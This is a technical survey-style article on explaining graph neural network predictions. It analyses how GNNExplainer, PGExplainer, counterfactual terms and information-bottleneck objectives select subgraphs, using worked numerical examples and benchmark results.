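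Removing edges whose weights fall below a cut-off can change the prediction. Suppose the five-edge network also subtracts a constant 1 from its total, so that it gives A a probability of 0.60 on the full graph and predicts B on an empty one. With a size penalty of 0.3 and no entropy penalty, the loss is lowest when the weights of the four supporting edges add up to 1.85, which gives A a probability of 0.70. If the weights are equal, each is 0.46, so a cut-off at 0.5 removes all four edges and the network predicts B. Keeping any two of them at full weight would have given A a probability of 0.73.

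*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes soft masks, whose weights can take any value between 0 and 1, from hard masks, whose weights are all 0 or 1. The entropy penalty is supposed to turn soft masks into hard ones, but *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) points out that it cannot guarantee this. A hard mask is unlikely with the default settings. PyTorch Geometric and DGL both take 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. PyTorch Geometric's optimiser, Adam, usually changes each mₑ by no more than about 0.01 per step, so 100 steps move it by at most about 1, which is enough to take a weight from 0.5 to 0.73 or 0.27. In the example in DGL's documentation, the weights printed for a MUTAG molecule range from 0.17 to 0.83. He and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.5 in one experiment to make sure the search converged.

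A mask that stays soft also creates inputs that don't exist in the data, since no molecule has 0.46 of a bond. The network's output may then reflect the fractional weights themselves, a problem that another survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), calls "introduced evidence".

The method still requires a cut-off. Ying and colleagues use the highest one that leaves at least K edges, keeping any ties. They then return the largest connected piece or, for node classification, the piece that contains the node. On their synthetic graphs they set K to the size of the planted motif, which a user with real data would not know. A fixed K also selects edges when none is more relevant than the others. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) includes a task in which the network must detect whether a molecule contains boron. About 98% of the molecules contain none, and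 in those no bond is more relevant than any other, but a cut at K = 10 would still highlight ten edges.

### What the edge gradients decide

The search follows gradients, and He and colleagues prove that its result can be predicted from the gradients alone if each edge's gradient keeps the same sign at every weight from 0 to 1. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the score of the predicted class changes with the edge's weight. The cross-entropy is lowest at a weight of 1 if the gradient is always positive, and at 0 if it is always negative. Only the sign matters, so the search pushes the weights of an edge with a slight positive effect and an edge that decides the prediction both toward 1.

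This suggests a method that needs much less computation, which He and colleagues call Positive Gradients. It computes all the edge gradients once on the full graph and gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They compared its masks with GNNExplainer's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks that are identical up to scale. In their simplest test, a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, in a graph where nearly all nodes are grey. The similarity was 0.998. It was 0.847 for a four-layer network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one.

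The red-and-blue test also shows the effect of the size penalty, which adds the same constant to the slope of the loss for every edge. An edge therefore gains weight only if its contribution exceeds that constant. Edges to grey neighbours have gradients close to zero, so without the penalty their weights would stay near their starting values. The penalty pushes these weights to 0, and the weights of edges to neighbours of the losing colour also end up at 0. As a result, GNNExplainer does not separate irrelevant edges from opposing ones. To test their remedy, He and colleagues ran GNNExplainer again with the other colour as the target and subtracted the second mask from the first. The difference had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients, so the second run recovers most of the missing information.

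The entropy penalty has no slope at a weight of 0.5 and pushes weights away from 0.5 on either side, so on average it has no effect at the start. The cross-entropy and the size penalty determine the first step, and the entropy penalty then pushes the weight further in the same direction. (In PyTorch Geometric, the first step uses the cross-entropy alone, because the code uses that step to find and exclude edges with a gradient of exactly zero.) If the gradient keeps its sign, as the proof requires, the entropy penalty only speeds up the optimization, but if the sign changes, it can preserve an early mistake. For example, in a graph with 60 edges, an edge whose weight has fallen to 0.3 gets a downward push of 0.014 from the entropy penalty and 0.005 from the size penalty, so it recovers only if its gain per unit of weight is above 0.019.

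He and colleagues measured how often the gradient changes sign as an edge's weight falls from 1 to 0, using networks trained on eight real datasets. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The proof therefore has little bearing on molecules, although GNNExplainer's masks still resembled Positive Gradients for them. He and colleagues also note that their theory mostly covers linear networks with two classes and treats edges one at a time.

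### One explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* introduced PGExplainer in 2020, which instead trains one small network to produce masks for a whole collection of predictions. For each edge, the small network receives the numbers that f computed for the nodes at its two ends. In node classification, it also receives the numbers for the node whose class is being explained, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another. It outputs a number ωₑ, and σ(ωₑ) is the probability of keeping the edge.

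To train it, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs and averages the cross-entropy over them. A plain random draw of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the method draws a number ε between 0 and 1 and sets

wₑ = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ωₑ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. As τ approaches zero, wₑ becomes 1 with probability σ(ωₑ) and 0 otherwise. Averaging the loss over samples removes the need for Jensen's inequality. But PGExplainer still treats the edges as independent once their ωₑ are fixed, and its sampled weights still lie between 0 and 1. It lowers τ from 5 to 2 during training because, the paper reports, small values hinder learning. At τ = 2, an edge with an even chance of selection has a weight between 0.27 and 0.73 in 76% of samples.

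The size penalty has a coefficient of 0.05 and the mask entropy a coefficient of 1.0. (The paper's formula applies the size penalty to the absolute value of ωₑ. Taken literally, that would push edges towards a probability of 0.5 rather than 0, so the intended target is presumably the weights.) The paper also proposes two further penalties. The budget penalty is

max(0, Σ wₑ − B),

which costs nothing until the total weight exceeds a chosen budget B. With B = 5, a total of 4.2 costs nothing and a total of 7 costs 2. Unlike the ordinary size penalty, it puts no pressure on an explanation that is already small enough.

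The connectivity penalty applies to pairs of edges that share a node:

−(1 − w₁) log(1 − w₂) − w₁ log w₂.

The penalty is 0.325 if two neighbouring edges both have weight 0.9 or both have weight 0.1, and 2.083 if one has weight 0.9 and the other 0.1. It therefore penalises disagreement between neighbouring edges rather than disconnected explanations. It also penalises a connected motif at every point where the motif joins the rest of the graph.

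The researchers left both of these extra penalties out of the main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. In a separate ablation, they varied the coefficients of the size, entropy and connectivity terms one at a time, but did not test the budget term. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random edge from the planted motif gets a higher weight than a random edge from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. PGExplainer did well without any penalties on four of the five synthetic datasets. The entropy penalty was important on the fifth, BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. These results are weak evidence that the size penalty is unnecessary, because AUC depends only on the order of the weights and not on how many edges are kept.

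The 2020 paper illustrates the connectivity penalty with pictures of a single explanation becoming connected as the coefficient rises. Its extended version, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues), reports that the average number of separate pieces fell from 1.62 to 1.50. The ideal is 1, so the penalty removed only about a fifth of the excess.

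The clearest benefit of PGExplainer is speed. Luo and colleagues found that GNNExplainer took 410 milliseconds to explain each MUTAG molecule, while a trained PGExplainer took 10. Training took 43 seconds, so PGExplainer becomes faster overall after a little over a hundred molecules.

### How accurate the basic methods are

In 2019, Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset. These are relative gains over two baselines, edge gradients and the attention weights of a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The AUC values that Luo and colleagues list for four synthetic datasets reproduce both figures. The 43.0% comes from Tree-Grid, where the motifs are 3-by-3 grids attached to a tree. GNNExplainer scored 0.875 on this dataset and attention scored 0.612. Gradients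 scored 0.667, so GNNExplainer's gain over them was 31%.

PGExplainer then beat GNNExplainer on all six datasets in its own paper, with the specially designed network from the GNNExplainer study. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard architecture, and most of the scores fell:

| AUC | GNNExplainer, original network | PGExplainer, original network | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
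|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

On BA-2motifs, both methods scored close to chance, although the GCN classified 95% of the test graphs correctly. Either the explainers failed or the GCN did not rely on the planted motifs.

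More recent comparisons are unfavourable to GNNExplainer. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) measures the overlap between the highest-ranked parts of an explanation and the known answer, as a fraction of their union. GNNExplainer scored between 0.34 and 0.57 on three benchmarks. Explanations from the paper's own networks, which are designed to make their computations easier to trace back to the input, scored between 0.84 and 0.96. The two methods explained different networks, so the gap does not come from the explanation method alone.

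Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid planted answers altogether. They delete edges in the order that an explainer ranks them, and measure how often this lowers the network's output faster than deletion in random order. A score of 0.5 is what random rankings would get, although ties count as failures and can pull scores down. In node classification GNNExplainer scored 0.54 for edges. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.87. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored 0.86 and took about 0.01 seconds per explanation against GNNExplainer's 0.87. (The study did not test PGExplainer, which fell outside its selection criteria.)

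Nerini and colleagues attribute the low score to noise, arguing that GNNExplainer has no access to the inside of the network and relies on random perturbations. But the code in PyTorch Geometric, on which their own software builds, does compute gradients through the network. The analysis by He and colleagues offers a better explanation. If every supporting edge moves toward a weight of 1 regardless of the size of its effect, the ranking used in a deletion test is a poor guide to which of those edges matter most. The test also measures whether edges are necessary, whereas GNNExplainer looks for edges that are sufficient. GNNExplainer did much better on node features, scoring 0.90 against 0.94 for both gradient methods.

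## Checking that the prediction depends on the selected subgraph

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look only for sufficient edges, so even an exhaustive search can return a subgraph whose removal does not change the prediction. This can happen when the network predicts a class by default or when the graph contains more evidence than the network needs.

### A class that the network predicts by default

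Suppose a network has to distinguish graphs with a house (class 1) from graphs with a five-node ring (class 0), as in BA-2motifs. It only needs to detect houses. It predicts class 1 when a graph contains a house and otherwise gives class 0 a probability of 0.95. An empty graph has no house, so the network also gives class 0 a probability of 0.95 for that graph.

In a graph that contains a ring, the empty subgraph has a cross-entropy of −log 0.95 = 0.051 (using natural logarithms). The ring and every other subgraph have the same cross-entropy, because none of them contains a house. A size penalty of 0.05 per edge adds 0.25 for the ring and nothing for the empty subgraph, so the empty subgraph is the best explanation.

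The same thing can happen in a network that responds slightly to the ring. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so no subgraph can improve on the empty one by more than 0.051. That improvement can offset the penalty for at most one edge at 0.05 per edge, or ten edges at the libraries' default of 0.005.

Networks do learn rules like this. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a graph network whose internal steps can be converted into small decision trees, which make its rule readable. It classified every test graph in BA-2motifs correctly. Its final tree predicts "ring" unless at least five nodes are in a state that marks them as part of a house. The importance scores derived from the trees covered the whole house in a house graph, but only one node of the ring in a ring graph. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* describes this as a general tendency of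 neural networks, which are "lazy" and learn a default option for one of the classes. With two classes, the training loss only requires the network to detect one of them.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised the problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). They called it a bias term, after the constant that a network adds to its scores regardless of the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their point that an explainer cannot find the motif of the default class because the network doesn't use it. If an explainer returned the ring here, its explanation would match the planted answer but misrepresent what the network uses.

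A default class may also have contributed to the near-chance scores that Luo and colleagues reported for both explainers on BA-2motifs with a GCN. It can't fully account for those scores, because it would spoil the explanations for only one of the two classes.

### Two motifs where one is enough

Another example is a network that gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 if the graph contains motif A, motif B or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. Motif A has three edges and motif B has four, and deleting any edge of a motif destroys it. The prediction to be explained is for a graph with 20 edges that contains both motifs.

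With the same penalty of 0.05 per edge, A alone has a loss of 0.051 + 0.15 = 0.201, B alone has 0.251, and the two together have 0.401. The best explanation is therefore A, although, as with the two nitro groups, deleting it leaves the probability of class 1 unchanged at 0.95.

Faber and colleagues call this kind of problem *redundant evidence*, a term that later papers use in more than one way. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) uses it to mean that a prediction has several correct explanations, as here. It can also mean that the network needs only part of a motif. Müller and colleagues found an example in Tree-Cycles, where the task is to recognise nodes on rings attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root of the tree, only ring nodes have exactly two neighbours, so their network classifies a node as part of a ring if it has neighbours with exactly two neighbours each. It does this after two rounds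 of message passing, before any node could have received information from the whole ring. The planted answer therefore includes parts of the ring that the network doesn't use for its prediction.

### The smallest subgraph that keeps the class

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* defines exactly what objectives of this kind select. A *trivial explanation* is a subgraph S of G that gets the same class as G, when no smaller subgraph of G does. In the two-motif example, A is the only trivial explanation. If B also had three edges, both would qualify. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, switched to the milder term "minimal explanation". (Faber and colleagues use "trivial explanation" for something else, namely a simple baseline such as "the nearest neighbours", which can match a planted answer although it takes no account of the network.)

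The paper proves that the usual training losses for self-explaining networks lead to trivial explanations. It considers two families of loss, each of which adds a penalty to the cross-entropy. GISST, a network from 2020, penalises the average edge weight and the mask entropy, much as GNNExplainer does. GSAT, from 2022, charges each edge for moving its weight p away from a fixed baseline r:

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

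Suppose that the selector has made up its mind about every edge. In GISST, this means a weight of 1 for edges inside S and 0 for the rest. The mask entropy is then zero, and what remains is the cross-entropy plus a constant times |S|/|E|. In GSAT, edges inside S have a weight of 1 and the rest stay at r. Each edge in S costs log(1/r), which is 0.69 for r = 0.5, and the others cost nothing. Both penalties are therefore proportional to the size of S. Suppose also that the classifier gives the true label for every graph and still does so when it sees only S. The cross-entropy is then already as low as it can be, and the only way to reduce the loss further is to shrink S. The minimum is the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. (Y is the true label in these losses, but on these assumptions it equals the prediction.)

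Those are strong assumptions, and real networks can miss the minimum when the size penalty is too strong or too weak. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, varied the size penalty of SMGNN, a network with a loss like GISST's, on BA-2motifs. Accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under weak penalties but fell to 93% at a coefficient of 0.5 and 81% at 1, so a strong penalty violates the assumption of perfect accuracy. Weak penalties leave surplus edges in the explanation. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* attributes the different explanations that networks give when trained from different random seeds to these surplus edges. The theorem is best read as describing which explanations the loss favors, which a trained network may not reach.

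*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* says its findings should carry over to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which is only partly right. The paper's definition considers only the predicted class, while the losses of these two explainers also depend on that class's probability. In the five-edge network from the earlier sections, one supporting edge is enough to keep the prediction at class A, but with a penalty of 0.005, GNNExplainer's loss is lowest when all four supporting edges are kept.

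A trivial explanation sometimes reveals very little about the network. The paper compares two rules, "the graph has at least one edge" and "the graph has no isolated node". They differ on a graph with three nodes and a single edge, which satisfies only the first. Both accept a triangle. A single edge with its two end nodes also satisfies both, and no smaller nonempty subgraph does, so each edge of the triangle is a trivial explanation under either rule. A graph that both rules reject has no edges, and any single node is then a trivial explanation under either rule. Someone who collected the trivial explanations for every graph on which the classifiers agree therefore couldn't tell which classifier was which, because the two sets of explanations would be identical.

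This result depends on discarding nodes along with edges. If we keep all three nodes of the triangle and remove only edges, a single remaining edge leaves one node isolated, so the second rule needs two edges. Edge masks like GNNExplainer's keep the nodes during the search, so they could distinguish these two rules.

A trivial explanation can also select the wrong part of the graph. Suppose the three nodes are u₁, u₂ and u₃, with an edge only between u₁ and u₂. The rule "no isolated node" rejects this graph because of u₃. But the classifier also rejects u₁ by itself, because without its neighbour it is an isolated node. Since u₁ is as small as u₃, it is an equally good trivial explanation.

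Trivial explanations can have zero necessity. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a graph has at least one edge. For any graph with two or more edges, a trivial explanation consists of one edge, and deleting it leaves at least one other, so the prediction doesn't change.

### Prime implicant explanations

A stricter definition comes from research on logical explanations of classifiers. S is a *prime implicant explanation* if every subgraph of G that contains S gets the same class as G, and no smaller part of S has this property. Adding other parts of G back to S therefore never changes the class, whereas a trivial explanation only has to get that class on its own.

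This is enough to separate the two rules. In the triangle, a single edge is not a prime implicant of "no isolated node", because adding the third node without its edges creates an isolated node. Two edges are a prime implicant, because together they touch all three nodes. The definition also fixes the case of the misplaced node. Adding u₂ and the edge between it and u₁ makes the classifier accept the graph, so u₁ is not a prime implicant. Nothing in G can give u₃ a neighbour, so u₃ is a prime implicant, and it is the only one.

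For many tasks, though, the stricter definition makes no difference. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that if a rule only requires a motif to be present, every trivial explanation of a graph that satisfies the rule is also a prime implicant. This is because once S contains the motif, adding more of G can't remove it. Most benchmarks for graph explanations use rules of this type, as do many practical problems in chemistry. For these, the paper calls trivial explanations ideal targets because they are the smallest subgraphs that provably suffice.

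This defends A well in the two-motif example, because A is a sound reason for the prediction and nothing else in the graph could overturn it. But it shows only that A is sufficient. "Has at least one edge" is a rule about presence, so the single edge with zero necessity is a prime implicant too. Whether sufficiency is enough depends on what the explanation is for. A correctly explains why the network predicted class 1, but someone who wants to change the prediction needs to know about B.

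A list of all the prime implicants would serve both purposes. Here it would contain A and B as separate entries, which would show that either is enough. For rules in propositional logic, the complete list determines the rule. But computing the list can be slow. If the network's rule is unknown, checking that A is a prime implicant requires running the network on every combination of the other 17 edges, or 131,072 graphs. At a millisecond each, this takes about two minutes. For a three-bond candidate in a molecule with 30 bonds, it takes 37 hours. There can also be exponentially many prime implicants.

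Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching*, offer a way to find several explanations with less computation. Their method, MatchExplainer, compares the graph with others of the same predicted class, extracts the structure it shares with each one, and keeps the shared structures that are enough by themselves to preserve that class. If some of the other graphs contain only motif A and some only motif B, it could find both. But it then returns only the candidate whose removal changes the prediction most. In the two-motif graph, removing either motif alone doesn't change the prediction, so the method has no basis for choosing between them.

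### Adding a term for the complement

Another remedy is to put necessity into the objective. Wu and colleagues set out two goals that appear in the literature: to maximise the information in S about what the network has learned, or to minimise the information in the complement. Combining them gives

maximise I(Y;S) − λ I(Y;G∖S),

where G∖S is the complement and λ sets the weight of the second term.

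Suppose that half the graphs in a collection contain both A and B, that the other half contain neither, and that the network separates them perfectly, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. Selecting A wherever it occurs gives S a full bit of information about the class. The complement still contains B, so it also carries a full bit, and the score is 1 − λ. To bring the complement's information down to zero, S has to include B as well. All of B has to go, because someone who knew the collection could recognise the motif from three of its four edges. (Even then the remainders must look alike in both halves, since a visible gap where a motif used to be would also give away the class.)

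Nobody can compute this quantity for a real network, so methods use the network's output on the complement instead. Under the bound from the earlier section, a low cross-entropy guarantees that a subgraph is informative, but a high one doesn't guarantee that the complement is uninformative, because the network may fail to recognise three edges of B.

One practical option is a *counterfactual* term, which rewards S if the network no longer predicts ŷ once S is gone. CF², a method from the same 2022 paper that measures sufficiency and necessity as percentages, combines such a term with a *factual* one, which rewards S for preserving the prediction. A simple loss of this type is

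−log q(ŷ|S) − λ log(1 − q(ŷ|G∖S)) + 0.05 |S|.

The table shows its values for the two-motif graph, first without the counterfactual term (λ = 0) and then with it (λ = 1).

| Selected subgraph | Edges | Probability of class 1 on S | Probability of class 1 on the complement | Loss, λ = 0 | Loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.996 | 5.991 |
| One edge of A, one of B | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.096 | 3.147 |
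| A | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.201 | 3.197 |
| A and one edge of B | 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| A and B | 7 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.453 |
| The whole graph | 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.051 | 1.103 |

The counterfactual term rules out A alone, but the new optimum is A plus a single edge of B rather than both motifs, because deleting one edge is enough to destroy B. The prediction now depends on the selected subgraph, which has only one more edge than before. But a reader sees one complete motif and one stray edge, and could easily mistake the stray edge for noise. A method that selects whole chemical groups instead of single edges would have to return both motifs, with seven edges instead of three.

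The second row shows why the factual term is needed. Removing two edges, one from each motif, is enough to change the network's prediction. A purely counterfactual loss would be lower for these two edges than for any other explanation in the table, even though they show neither motif.

The explanation has to grow with the number of copies. For a graph with ten copies of a three-edge motif, it needs at least 12 edges (one full copy and one edge from each of the others), or 30 if the copies must stay whole. The rule "has at least one edge" is the extreme case, because every edge is a copy and an explanation with any necessity has to contain the entire graph. If a network follows this rule with the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the loss above selects the whole graph only up to 59 edges. From 60 edges on, the size penalty outweighs the gain in necessity, and the best explanation is again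 a single edge whose removal doesn't change the prediction.

The search is harder in these cases because partial progress doesn't change the prediction. In a graph with three interchangeable motifs, A, B and C, a search that has found A makes no difference to the prediction by adding an edge of B. C still supports the prediction, so the search has to break B and C at the same time.

CAL, a self-explaining network, is trained to be undecided when given the complement, instead of moving to another class. According to Tai and colleagues, the first of its three loss terms is the usual cross-entropy on S, with the true label as Y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction from the complement and a uniform distribution.

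This term can fail completely for an already trained network with two classes. In the two-motif example, removing A leaves class 1 with a probability of 0.95, and removing both motifs leaves it with 0.05. The divergence from 0.5/0.5 is 0.495 in both cases, so the term doesn't favor removing both motifs, and A remains the best explanation. The term would work if the network gave each class a probability of 0.5 when both motifs were absent. CAL trains the network together with the selector, so the network can learn to predict 0.5 for complements.

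CAL's last term combines the network's internal representation of one graph's selected subgraph with that of another graph's complement, and requires the prediction to match the first graph's label. This mainly tests sufficiency, but it also somewhat discourages leaving duplicates in the complement. If the selector leaves B in the complement of a class-1 graph, that complement may be paired with the selection from a class-0 graph. The network would then tend to predict class 1, which is wrong for that pair, and the loss would rise.

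### Why no subgraph can show an absence

None of these terms for the complement changes the result for the default class. In the house-or-ring network, every subgraph of a ring graph, including every complement, gets class 0 with probability 0.95. The counterfactual term is therefore 2.996 for every selection, and the divergence from the uniform distribution is also constant. Only the size penalty varies, so the empty subgraph still has the lowest loss.

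The stricter definition doesn't help either. No part of a ring graph contains a house, so the empty subgraph is a prime implicant here, just as it was a sufficient explanation for graphs without cycles.

The network predicted class 0 because the graph has no house. An explanation made of pieces of the graph can't contain something the graph lacks, so a better search or a different penalty could not solve this problem. The empty explanation is accurate in the sense that no part of the graph was responsible for the prediction, but it doesn't show that the missing house was the reason.

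Before explaining a prediction, one can easily run the network on an empty graph. If the network still gives the predicted class a high probability, a method that looks for subgraphs whose deletion changes the prediction will find little. The result of this check depends on how one represents an empty graph and on how the network responds to an input unlike any in its training data.

A subgraph of G cannot show what is missing from G. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as a graph that is as close as possible to G but gets a different class. This definition allows additions as well as deletions. For example, adding an edge between two non-neighbouring nodes of a five-node ring turns it into a house, because the edge divides the ring into a square and a triangle. "With this edge, the network would have predicted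 class 1" is a useful explanation of the class-0 prediction.

The alternative is to state the rule itself. The decision tree of Müller and colleagues does this for BA-2motifs by predicting "ring" when a graph has fewer than five house nodes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes a network with two channels, one that selects a subgraph and one that applies a simple linear rule to the sums of the node features. The paper tests it on random graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to decide which colour is more common. No small subgraph could explain the answer. The version built on GSAT learned to use only the rule, and its test accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the researchers switched the rule off. In another task, a graph was positive if it contained a cycle and at least two red nodes. The network used both channels, and switching off either one reduced its accuracy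 from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

On five real datasets, the extra channel changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so its main benefit is a clearer explanation. It can express only some absences. A sum over node features can express "no boron atoms" as a count of zero, but it can't express "no house", because whether a node belongs to a house depends on its connections rather than its features.

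## Penalising information about the input, and explanations that only encode the label

The objectives so far keep an explanation small by limiting its edges to K or adding a penalty for each edge, but the right number of edges differs from graph to graph. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022), which introduced GSAT, gives the solubility of molecules as an example. The groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group of ten carbons and nine hydrogens, and a molecule may contain several relevant groups scattered across it. A limit small enough to isolate the chlorine would cut off part of the large group, while one large enough for that group would add irrelevant atoms around the chlorine. GSAT therefore limits the information that the explanation carries about the input graph, rather than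 the number of edges.

### The graph information bottleneck

The *graph information bottleneck* selects the subgraph that solves

minimise I(G;S) − α I(S;Y).

The first term penalises information about the input graph, and the second is the familiar reward for information about the class. α sets how many bits about the graph one bit about the class offsets. The objective is meant to make S keep whatever is relevant to the class and drop everything else about G, however many edges that takes.

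Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the general principle in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), long before graph networks. Its early uses included grouping English words by meaning and classifying documents. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) applied it to graph networks, but to learn node representations that would withstand deliberate tampering with the graph, not to produce explanations. *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used it to pick out subgraphs, with the true label as Y and a classifier trained on the selected subgraphs.

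If the selector makes no random choices, then G determines S, and I(G;S) equals H(S), the entropy of the selected subgraphs across the collection. Two selections count as the same subgraph here if they match in shape and features, wherever they sit in their graphs. H(S) measures how much the selections vary, not their size. If every molecule in a collection contains the same scaffold of 20 bonds, a selector that always returns the scaffold has an H(S) of zero, because its output never changes. Adding the scaffold to every explanation doesn't increase H(S) either. If a selector instead returns a single bond, and eight types of bond are equally common among its selections, H(S) is 3 bits. Miao and colleagues note that penalising I(G;S) still tends to favour small subgraphs, because there are fewer different ones to choose from.

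Nobody can compute I(G;S) exactly on real data. Yu and colleagues train an extra network to estimate it. Miao and colleagues use an upper bound, which compares the selector's distribution of subgraphs for each graph with a fixed reference distribution. In GSAT, this bound gives the per-edge penalty described in the previous section. At the paper's default of r = 0.7, the penalty is about 0.51 bits for each edge that the selector is certain to keep. The bound therefore depends on the subgraph's size, even though I(G;S) itself does not.

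Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, study the information bottleneck as an objective for explaining trained networks. Their version penalises information about the input and still limits the average number of edges.

Some of these papers get a sign wrong when they describe the objective in prose. Huang and colleagues write of minimising the information between S and Y and maximising the conditional entropy, and Zhang and colleagues have the same sentence in *MixupExplainer*. Huang and colleagues' equations correctly do the opposite. *i-WiViG* (2025), a paper on image classification with graph networks, describes the bottleneck as *maximising* the information between the subgraph and the input graph, which would make the whole graph the best explanation.

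### Why the best answers can be empty

A selector that works from G alone, perhaps with some random choices, can't give S more information about Y than about G. This is the data processing inequality again: I(G;S) ≥ I(S;Y). Putting it into the objective gives

I(G;S) − α I(S;Y) ≥ (1 − α) I(S;Y).

If α is below 1, the right-hand side is never negative, so no selector can achieve a loss below zero. A selector that returns the same subgraph for every input, such as the empty subgraph, achieves exactly zero because its output carries no information.

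If α is above 1, the right-hand side is lowest when I(S;Y) reaches its maximum, H(Y), so the loss can't fall below (1 − α)H(Y). An explanation that only copies the label reaches this bound, because it carries H(Y) bits about the class and H(Y) bits about the graph. At α = 1, a constant explanation and a copy of the label both have a loss of zero.

The argument for the constant holds for any labels. The copy requires a selector that can determine Y from G, which is always possible if Y is the class that f predicts, since the selector can run f.

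Kolchinsky and colleagues prove both results for information bottlenecks in general. Their weight, β, is on the other term, so it equals 1/α. They call such solutions trivial, in a different sense from the "trivial explanations" of the previous section. They also show that replacing the weight α with a fixed budget doesn't help. Suppose S may carry at most 0.5 bits about G, and the two classes are equally common. A selector that reveals the class for a random half of the graphs, and returns nothing for the rest, conveys 0.5 bits about the class, which is the most any selector can convey on that budget. A mixture of this kind is optimal for every budget up to H(Y), and a plain copy of the label is optimal for any larger budget.

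There may be interesting solutions with the same score, but the objective gives no reason to prefer them. We can see why by splitting the first term. When G determines Y,

I(G;S) = I(S;Y) + I(G;S|Y),

where I(G;S|Y) is what S reveals about the graph to someone who already knows its class. The loss is therefore I(G;S|Y) + (1 − α) I(S;Y). For α above 1, the ideal S identifies the class and reveals nothing that distinguishes one graph from another within it. But an explanation of one particular prediction usually has to do just that, by showing which of several possible reasons applied to this graph.

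Kolchinsky and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a bottleneck penalty on a small hidden layer. Without the penalty, the layer carried about 11.5 bits of information about the image. With a mild penalty, its activity collapsed into ten tight clusters, one per digit, and carried only the 3.3 bits needed to name the digit. With a stronger penalty, it collapsed into a single cluster. Ordinary gradient descent therefore found both solutions that the theory predicts, but the switch between them came at β ≈ 0.45, or α ≈ 2.2, instead of the theoretical α = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

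Squaring the penalty gave intermediate results, with three or six clusters, but the groupings were not meaningful. One run with three clusters put all the 1s in one cluster, all the 7s in another and the other eight digits in the third. Other runs with the same settings divided the digits differently.

Real labels contain errors, so when Y is the true label it may only nearly be a function of G. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the problem then persists approximately. For any budget, some mixture of the constant and the copy comes within

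−3ε log ε + 5ε log c

of the best possible information about the class, where c is the number of classes and ε is twice the fraction of labels that depart from a fixed rule. With two classes and 0.05% of labels departing from the rule, this is 0.035 bits. With 0.5% it is already 0.25 bits, a quarter of everything there is to know about a balanced label, so the guarantee soon becomes weak as noise increases.

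### A code that beats the true motifs

Suppose a collection has 1,024 equally likely graphs, split evenly between two classes. Every graph in class 0 contains a five-node ring. Half of the graphs in class 1 contain a house, and the other half contain a 3-by-3 grid. The network f classifies every graph correctly by detecting these motifs. Every graph also contains an edge of type a and an edge of type b, which don't affect f's prediction.

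One selector returns the true motif. Its output is a ring half the time, a house a quarter of the time and a grid a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Of these, 1 bit is about the class, so the loss is 1.5 − α. Another selector returns edge a for every graph in class 0 and edge b for every graph in class 1. Its output has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it about the class, so its loss is 1 − α.

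| Selection | I(G;S) | I(S;Y) | Loss, α = 0.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a for class 0, b for class 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The true motif | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
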